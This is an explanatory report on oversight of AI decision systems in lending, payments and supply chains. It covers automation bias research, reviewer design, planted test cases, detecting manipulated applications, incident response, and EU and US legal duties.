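Human overrides do not always make decisions worse. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports that giving bankers at a European savings bank the final say over AI investment advice did not reduce its quality. However, Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which adding a person made people more willing to use an automated system but lowered its accuracy. A firm that adds a reviewer to reassure customers still needs to check whether the reviewer improves its decisions.

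### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Making people think before they accept the advice can reduce automation bias. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 online workers, who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a pictured meal with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one version also showed them when the AI's confidence was low. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which made them decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

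| Result when the AI was wrong | No AI | Suggestion and explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI's whole wrong replacement | – | 30% | 26% |

The forcing designs clearly helped with the first step, but the difference between 30% and 26% could be due to chance. Even with these designs, people did worse than those who had never seen the AI's mistakes.

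Counting both the questions the AI got right and those it got wrong, the forcing designs did no better overall than simple explanations. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that when the AI was right, the forcing designs lowered the share of people who removed the right ingredient from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that people who resisted more bad advice also rejected more good advice. That trade-off may still suit a lender, which loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan.

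Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing designs, so their experiment can't show that judging first is better than waiting. Green and Chen provide better evidence: loan scores in their experiment rose from 0.802 to 0.813 when workers judged first. Part of this gain came from practice. The workers' first estimates, made before they saw the model's estimate for that loan, scored 0.799 on average, compared with 0.757 for people who never saw the model's estimates. The workers had apparently learned from the model's earlier estimates. A reviewer who learns to judge like the model may also learn to miss the same things, so a lender should occasionally give reviewers batches of cases with no recommendation.

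### Explanations, sources and time

An explanation may make wrong advice more convincing. Bansal and colleagues asked online workers to classify beer and book reviews or answer law-school entrance questions, with about 100 people in each version of each task. On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. Together they reached 89% when the workers saw the model's confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced the model. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the model when it was right, and on two of the three tasks also when it was wrong.

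The researchers then tried showing the case for both answers whenever the model was unsure. People became more sceptical of uncertain advice, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. This remedy can fail against manipulation because a good forgery can make the model confident, and the reviewer would then see only the case for approval.

Fluent written explanations are no safer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed an AI's predictions more often when they came with a neutral written explanation. In the first experiment of *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analyses did not significantly change accuracy or how often people followed wrong advice. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) examined an AI agent that investigated fraud cases and could depart from the detector's classification. The agent's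 coherent reasons were a source of misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement.

An explanation of a model's recommendation can be accurate and still mislead the reviewer when someone has manipulated the inputs. If an applicant falsely claims an income of €3,200 a month, the explanation may correctly attribute the recommendation to her low ratio of debt payments to income. The explanation is useful only if the reviewer takes it as a reason to check the income.

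She can do this more easily if the screen shows where each figure came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. For the invented loan applicant from the beginning, whose false income gives a 6.0% probability of default, the display might look like this:

| Field | Value | Source | Confirmed? | Result with the worst plausible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €3,200 | Payslip from the applicant | No | €2,500: 8.3%, refuse |
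| Years in job | 3 | Applicant | No | 2: 6.6%, approve |
| Missed payments | 1 | Credit bureau | Yes | – |

The reviewer can see that the approval depends on an unconfirmed income and would not change if the applicant had spent one year more or less in the job.

The effect of such a display on manipulated loans is unknown. The nearest evidence comes from fact-checking. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people judged claims with help from an AI and two evidence documents. Of these, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and they rated the evidence as useful more often than anything else on the screen. They still followed the AI's advice 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right. Everyone had the documents, so the study does not show how much they helped.

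Reviewers may also avoid information if they have a reason to. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) found that people acting as lenders sought an AI's predictions but avoided its explanations when their bonus depended on repayment, apparently because they did not want to learn that the AI penalised women or non-white borrowers. A lender should therefore show the verification status on the main screen instead of behind a button.

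More time per case helps mainly when the reviewer uses it to learn something new. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment gave people time to think but no new information. In a microloan experiment reported in *1 + 1 > 2?* (Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang, 2025), evaluators made better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the model's explanations. The Chinese loan officers' half-hour interviews similarly seem to have helped most when they revealed facts missing from the file.

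### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a fairly good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if manipulation is rare. In an invented month, a system recommends 1,000 approvals, 10 of them based on manipulated applications. Reviewers flag 60% of the manipulated cases and 5% of the honest ones:

manipulated cases flagged = 10 × 0.60 = 6

honest cases flagged = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about 6 of the 56 flags, or 11%, are correct, and four manipulated cases go through. If the lender refused everyone its reviewers flagged, it would turn away about eight honest applicants for each manipulated case it stopped. A flag should therefore lead to a further check, and the lender should refuse the loan only if that check supports the suspicion.

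If a first review takes 10 minutes and following up a flag takes an hour, the lender needs about 222 hours a month to catch six cases. It can do better by choosing which cases to review. If it can identify 200 riskier applications that include 8 of the 10 manipulated ones, it could give them the same quick review, or spend 40 minutes on each and contact an independent source. The last row assumes that the longer review catches 80% of manipulated cases and flags 2% of honest ones.

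| Review | Manipulated cases caught | Honest cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, 10 minutes each | 6.0 | 49.5 | 11% | 222 |
| Riskiest 200, 10 minutes each | 4.8 | 9.6 | 33% | 48 |
| Riskiest 200, 40 minutes each | 6.4 | 3.8 | 63% | 144 |

The longer review of fewer cases catches slightly more manipulation, takes about two thirds of the time, and troubles far fewer honest applicants. This works only if the lender can identify the risky cases. The model's score is a poor guide because a successful manipulation makes an application look safe. Better signs are an approval that depends on an unconfirmed field, a conflict between two sources, or several attempts with different figures.

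Adding a second reviewer can increase the number of cases caught or reduce false alarms, depending on the rule for combining their opinions. If two reviewers each perform like the first one on all 1,000 cases and make unrelated mistakes, the results are:

| Flag a case when | Manipulated cases caught | Honest cases flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only reviewer objects | 6.0 | 49.5 | 11% |
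| Either of two reviewers objects | 8.4 | 96.5 | 8% |
| Both reviewers object | 3.6 | 2.5 | 59% |

None of the experiments above tested a second reviewer, and the assumption that two reviewers make unrelated mistakes is optimistic when both read the same forged file. If the second reviewer sees the first reviewer's opinion, she may agree with it. She is more useful if she starts without seeing that opinion and checks a different source.

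### Which cases a person should see

A lender can let the system approve an application automatically if independent sources have confirmed every field that could change the result. A person should review any other application if the loan is large, the sources conflict, or the system would no longer approve it if the unconfirmed fields had worse but plausible values. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of the automatic approvals, so that nobody can be certain of avoiding human review.

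The same approach suits payments and stock orders. An analyst should review any transfer that is unusually large for the customer and goes to a new recipient, even if its fraud score is low. A planner should review any order larger than the customer's recent sales can explain, whatever quantity the software recommends.

If these rules select more cases than staff can check properly, narrowing the rules is better than recording hurried checks as reviews.

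### What the reviewer must check and may refuse

The reviewer should first record her own view of each case without seeing the recommendation. She should then confirm at least one fact that the decision depends on with an independent source. For a loan, she might confirm the applicant's income with the tax office. A fraud analyst can call the cardholder on a number the bank held before any recent change to the account. A planner can compare an order with the customer's sales to final buyers. The system should not let her close the case until she has entered the source and what she learned from it.

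She sees the recommendation only after this, and then decides. If she disagrees with it, she should name the fact that justifies the override. The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and this rule provides some. It also discourages overrides based on a hunch or on liking the applicant. Overrides that turn a refusal into an approval need particular care, because the European loan officers got the same result by re-entering customers' debts. A second person should confirm any new figure before the lender pays out.

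The reviewer also needs the authority to stop a case. The lender should hold the money until she has finished, and her manager should not be able to release it without leaving a record.

A reviewer's pay should not depend on the number of approvals. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began explicitly counting defaults when it evaluated loan officers. Chen and colleagues found that officers' use of soft information then added more value and that personal connections did less harm. But complex cases and fatigue did more harm, perhaps because officers had to think harder under the new policy. A lender that makes reviewers responsible for bad loans should also limit how many cases they handle. It should count wrongful refusals too, or reviewers can protect themselves by refusing everyone who looks slightly unusual.

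### Measuring the review with planted cases

A lender can learn little from ordinary results about whether its reviewers catch manipulation. In the example of 1,000 approvals, a reviewer who accepted every recommendation unread would be right 99% of the time. The lender can test its reviewers by mixing made-up applications, whose true facts it knows, into their normal work.

The test needs both manipulated and honest cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, when people accept incorrect AI advice, from under-reliance, when they reject correct advice. If the system recommends approving all the planted cases, the two rates are

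over-reliance = manipulated cases approved / all manipulated cases planted

under-reliance = honest cases refused / all honest cases planted

The lender should measure how often a reviewer refuses honest cases as well as manipulated ones, because a reviewer who refuses 90% of the manipulated cases may also refuse 60% of the honest ones. The honest cases should include some that look odd, such as an applicant who really has two employers.

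Some planted cases should contain a mistake that is visible in the file, and others should contain a lie that reviewers can detect only by checking an outside source. For the second kind, the lender has to set up that source in advance, for example by asking a payroll company to hold a test record with the true income. Otherwise the test measures only whether reviewers can spot obvious forgeries. The lender must also make sure that it never funds a planted case or adds one to the model's training data.

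A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of manipulated cases that reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A lender with few reviewers can combine several months of results, provided that its procedure has not changed. The measured rate may still be too high, because planting many cases makes manipulation more common than usual, which may make reviewers more alert.

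Staff should know that some cases are tests, but not which ones. It may be better to discuss results in batches than after each case. In Green and Chen's loan experiment, people who learned the outcome after every case made worse estimates than those who did not, partly because they started giving extreme answers. But how a single loan turns out is largely a matter of luck, so feedback on planted cases with known answers may do less harm.

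The lender should also look at how reviewers missed a case. If they rang the number on a forged payslip, they need a better source of contact details. If they never made the call, the lender should find out whether they had time to, since more training in spotting forgeries will not help. The lender can use the share of manipulated test cases that reviewers approve as the chance of acceptance in its loss formula, instead of guessing.

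## Monitor decisions, respond to manipulation and meet the legal duties

Planted cases test for manipulation the lender has already thought of. To notice other kinds, the lender has to watch its ordinary decisions for patterns that honest customers seldom produce.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 8%. It groups three months of applications by that estimate, then fits a smooth curve to the groups far from the cut-off to work out how many applications to expect near it. (The numbers are invented.)

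| Estimated probability of default | Expected applications | Actual applications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.4–7.6% | 190 | 193 | Approve |
| 7.6–7.8% | 195 | 204 | Approve |
| 7.8–8.0% | 200 | 290 | Approve |
| 8.0–8.2% | 205 | 128 | Refuse |
| 8.2–8.4% | 210 | 188 | Refuse |
| 8.4–8.6% | 215 | 213 | Refuse |

The groups that passed contain 102 more applications than expected, and the groups that failed contain 101 fewer. About 100 applications therefore seem to have moved from failing to passing. Chance can't plausibly explain an excess of 90 in one group, because a count of 200 typically varies by about 14.

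The loan officers who re-entered customers' debts produced a similar pattern, but honest applicants can too. If the lender's website suggests a smaller loan to applicants who narrowly fail, many will take it and really become better risks.

Waiting for defaults is a slow way to find out which explanation is right. If the 90 extra applicants have a true risk of 12%, their group will produce about 27 defaults instead of 23, a difference that chance could easily cause. Checking 50 of the group's incomes against tax records would be faster, because about 15 would be false if all 90 had lied.

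Bunching reveals only people who aim for the cut-off. An applicant who overstates her income by 60% may clear it easily and not show up in the bunching, so the lender needs other signals.

| Signal | Possible manipulation | Innocent explanation | What helps to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases bunched just past a cut-off | Someone adjusts figures until they pass | Applicants borrow less in order to qualify | Which fields changed |
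| Repeated submissions with changed fields | Someone is searching for figures that pass | Typing errors; comparing loan sizes | Whether facts changed, such as debts, or only choices, such as the loan amount |
| Identical documents from unrelated applicants | A shared forgery | One employer's payroll software | Whether only the layout matches, or also the serial number |
| Early defaults | Borrowers overstated what they could afford | A factory closure; a failed direct debit | Whether the defaults share a broker or type of document |
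| Cancelled orders | Inflated or duplicate orders | Late deliveries; falling sales | Whether the customer cancels when a shortage ends |
| Falling override rate | Forgeries now fool the reviewers too, or reviewers have stopped checking | The model has improved | Results on planted test cases |

Two signals don't always make a stronger case than one, because they can have the same innocent cause. If a factory with 300 workers closes, a lender may see both identical payslip layouts and a wave of early defaults.

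A lender that tracks these six signals in 50 branches every week makes 300 weekly comparisons. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the lender will get about three false alarms a week. A signal, like a reviewer's flag, should therefore only prompt a further check.

### Why some cases need checking at random

Signals of manipulation help investigators find patterns that somebody has already thought of. If a lender investigates only suspicious cases, it can't tell whether the rest are honest or well forged. It also needs to check a random sample of cases against independent sources, whatever their scores.

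Suppose a lender approves 20,000 applications a year and checks a random 400 of them before paying out, at €30 per check. The sample costs €12,000, or 60 cents per approved application. If it finds 12 material misstatements, the estimated rate is 3%, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1.7% and 5.2%. If each of those 12 loans would have cost the lender €4,000, stopping them saves €48,000, four times the cost of the sample.

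Unfinished checks can make the estimate unreliable. If 40 of the 400 applicants never send the permission that the tax office requires, those 40 may include most of those who lied. The lender should count them separately. If the other 360 checks find 12 misstatements, the share in the whole sample could be anywhere from 3% (12 of 400) to 13% (52 of 400).

Payment fraud is rarer, so a simple random sample finds very little. Suppose a bank approves a million payments a month and misses 400 frauds. Asking the cardholder about 10,000 random payments, at 50 cents each, costs €5,000 and uncovers about four. If 300 of the missed frauds are among the 100,000 approved payments with the highest scores, the bank can split its checks:

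| Approved payments | Number | Checked | Missed frauds found, on average | Each one stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100,000 | 5,000 | 15 | 20 frauds |
| All others | 900,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 | 180 frauds |

The same budget now uncovers about 16 frauds. The bank must multiply each fraud it finds by the number in the last column, or it will overstate the share of fraud among high-scoring payments. It should keep the second row, even though that row will produce one fraud or none in most months, because a new trick that earns low scores would appear only there.

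A sample of approvals cannot show whether the system refuses good customers. The lender can check the facts in some refused applications, but to learn whether those applicants would have repaid, it has to lend to a few of them. In the earlier example, applicants with a 12% risk of default lost the lender €300 each, so lending to 200 of them would cost €60,000. Loans a tenth of the size might cut that to €6,000, although people may repay small loans more reliably than large ones. A bank shouldn't release payments it believes to be fraudulent to test its fraud detector, but it can hold them and ring the cardholder.

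### What to do after finding manipulation

Suppose a lender discovers that 60 applications over eight weeks contained copies of one forged payslip. It has paid out 45 of the loans, and the other 15 are pending.

It first contains the damage by holding the 15 loans not yet paid out and stopping automatic approval of applications that depend on an uploaded payslip. Closing the whole system would also delay applicants whose income the tax office has confirmed. A payment firm would hold similar transfers, and a manufacturer would suspend any production order that relied on the suspect sales figures.

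Next, the lender preserves the evidence before anyone corrects it. For each case, it keeps the original files, every earlier attempt, the values the model received, the score, the cut-off, the model version and the reviewer's notes. If a language model read the documents, the lender should also keep the exact text that model received, including any text invisible on the page.

The lender then obtains verified incomes and scores the applications again with the version of the model that made the original decisions, because a newer version would mix the effect of the false payslips with the effect of the update. Of the 45 paid loans, perhaps 14 would have passed anyway, 26 would have failed, and five can't be checked because the borrowers have no usable record. The false payslips changed the decision in the 26 that would have failed.

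The training data comes next, and here correcting records is usually better than deleting them. In the earlier example of 1,000 gift-card purchases, cardholders reported 80 of 120 frauds, and the detector approved similar payments because their score was below 0.1:

| Treatment of the 40 unreported frauds | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them labelled as legitimate | 80/1,000 = 0.080 | Approve |
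| Delete them | 80/960 = 0.083 | Approve |
| Relabel them as fraud | 120/1,000 = 0.120 | Send to analyst |

Deleting the records removes the false labels but leaves the detector without examples of the fraud. Loan records need the verified income and the amount the borrower repaid. If the lender has retrained its model since the first forged payslip arrived, it may have to go back to the version from before then until it can train a new one on clean data.

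Forecasts that update every week need recalculating from the date of the false figure. In the smoothing example, 50 false sales added 10 units to the forecast. Four weeks later, the forecast would still be about four units too high, even if every later report was accurate.

The lender then looks for honest people whom the incident harmed. A fraudster may have applied in someone else's name and left a debt on that person's credit record. Other applicants may have waited weeks for a loan because of the new checks, or been refused by a model trained on false records. The lender should contact these people itself, because a refused applicant cannot know that someone else's forgery affected the decision.

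Reporting comes last in this sequence, but legal deadlines may start when the firm discovers the problem, so it should involve a lawyer from the first day. The firm may have to inform the police, its financial supervisor or, if someone stole customers' data, the data-protection authority. It should also tell the model's supplier, because the supplier's other customers may have the same weakness.

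### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its most demanding duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess an individual's creditworthiness or produce a credit score, but not systems for detecting financial fraud.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain which AI systems count as high-risk. The Commission published them for consultation in May, when they were still open to revision.

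| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Credit score for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes, even if a person makes the final decision |
| Credit assessment of a company | No, even if its owner backs the loan |
| Detector of forged payslips | No, even if the lender uses the result to assess credit |
| Tool that tells applicants how their answers affect their chances | No, if it is separate from the formal assessment |

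These boundaries don't match the risk of manipulation. The tool in the last row could help a dishonest applicant find the smallest lie that works. A forgery detector can also seriously harm honest applicants, as the high rejection rates for genuine identity cards showed.

A lender cannot avoid the duties by splitting one system into several parts. Under the draft, the European Commission treats linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A language model that reads payslips and passes the income to a credit model would therefore probably count as part of a high-risk system.

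Article 14 of the Act requires a high-risk system to let the people who oversee it understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. The article doesn't set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that they must catch, but a lender could use its results from planted cases as evidence of effective oversight.

Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, a system must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and to inputs designed to make the model err. The requirement covers evasion, but it's less clear that it covers an ordinary false income figure, because the model may be responding correctly to a false record. EU lending law addresses that problem more directly by requiring mortgage lenders to verify the information they use to assess a borrower, where necessary with independently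 verifiable documents. A similar rule for other consumer credit is due to apply from 20 November 2026.

The duties for high-risk credit systems do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation says the delay was necessary partly because technical standards were late.

Even then, private firms' systems already in use will have to comply only if their design changes significantly after that date. Replacing a logistic regression with a neural network would probably count as significant, but it is less clear whether routine retraining would. An old model with known weaknesses could therefore stay outside these duties for years, but a lender has financial reasons to test it much sooner.

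### When a credit score is itself a decision

EU data-protection law already applies to automated credit decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered whether a score alone can be such a decision. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved.

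A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind it. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

The CJEU rejected that argument for cases in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused the loan when a consumer's score was too low. The CJEU concluded that producing such a decisive score was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency would owe people no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

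Such scoring is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Even when an exception applies, the person must have safeguards. Depending on the exception, these include the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the result. When a national law authorises the scoring, the CJEU says the safeguards must also include measures to correct inaccurate data and keep the risk of error low.

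The judgment sets no percentage at which a lender "draws strongly" on a score. But if human reviewers override only one recommendation in a thousand, the lender will find it hard to argue that its reviewers make the decisions. A falling override rate can therefore indicate legal risk as well as automation bias.

### American guidance and the duty to give reasons

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other federal bank regulators, replaced SR 11-7, the supervisory letter American banks had followed for 15 years when managing the risks of their models. It also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

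The new guidance recommends comparing a model's output with real outcomes, monitoring the model as customers and markets change, and having independent experts challenge it. Under the guidance, banks should do the same for models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret, and should consider risks that affect several models at once, such as reliance on the same data. Lenders can monitor for manipulation within this framework, although the guidance sets no specific test for it.

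The guidance isn't binding, and the regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

It also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, which the Federal Reserve describes as new and rapidly changing. It covers a bank's ordinary credit model but would not cover the language-model agents tested in PIBench. The regulators say a bank's existing risk controls should guide its use of such tools. According to KPMG, they also plan to ask the public for information about AI models. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described this request as still planned.

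By contrast, the duty to explain a refusal is binding. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must generally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell her how to request them. It cannot simply say that her score was too low. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and tell her that she can dispute errors.

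A lender still has this duty when its model is complex or an input is unconfirmed. If it refuses an application because it could not verify the applicant's income, it should give that reason, which is included in the official sample notice. Refusing a card payment at the till generally does not count as a refusal of credit that requires such a notice.

A notice that gives the reasons for a refusal can help an honest applicant correct a mistake, but it can also show a dishonest one which figure to change before she applies again. The lender doesn't have to reveal the exact cut-off or the model's weights, and if she returns with a better figure, the lender can verify it.

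### What binds supply-chain systems

Very little of this law applies to software that forecasts demand or orders stock. The AI Act's credit category covers individuals, so it excludes models that rate the finances of corporate suppliers. Critical infrastructure is another high-risk category, but it covers only "safety components" in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Digital Omnibus says a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function.

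The boundary is less clear for maintenance. Under the draft guidelines, a system that detects when infrastructure needs repair can be high-risk if skipping the repair could directly cause physical harm. But the same draft excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines, because independent safety systems keep working without it. A utility that uses AI to schedule repairs should therefore get legal advice on its own system. Warehouse software may also be high-risk under the employment rules if it assigns tasks to workers based on their individual behaviour.

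Firms that use AI systems in the EU must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the EU softened this duty in July. EU cybersecurity law also requires many medium-sized and large firms in sectors such as food and transport to manage security risks and report significant incidents, whether or not they use AI. These rules may cover someone who breaks into a sales database, but they do little about a customer who places a genuine order for twice what she needs.

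A manufacturer has to deal with that customer mainly through contract terms, such as access to sales data and cancellation charges, which it should agree on before a shortage begins.
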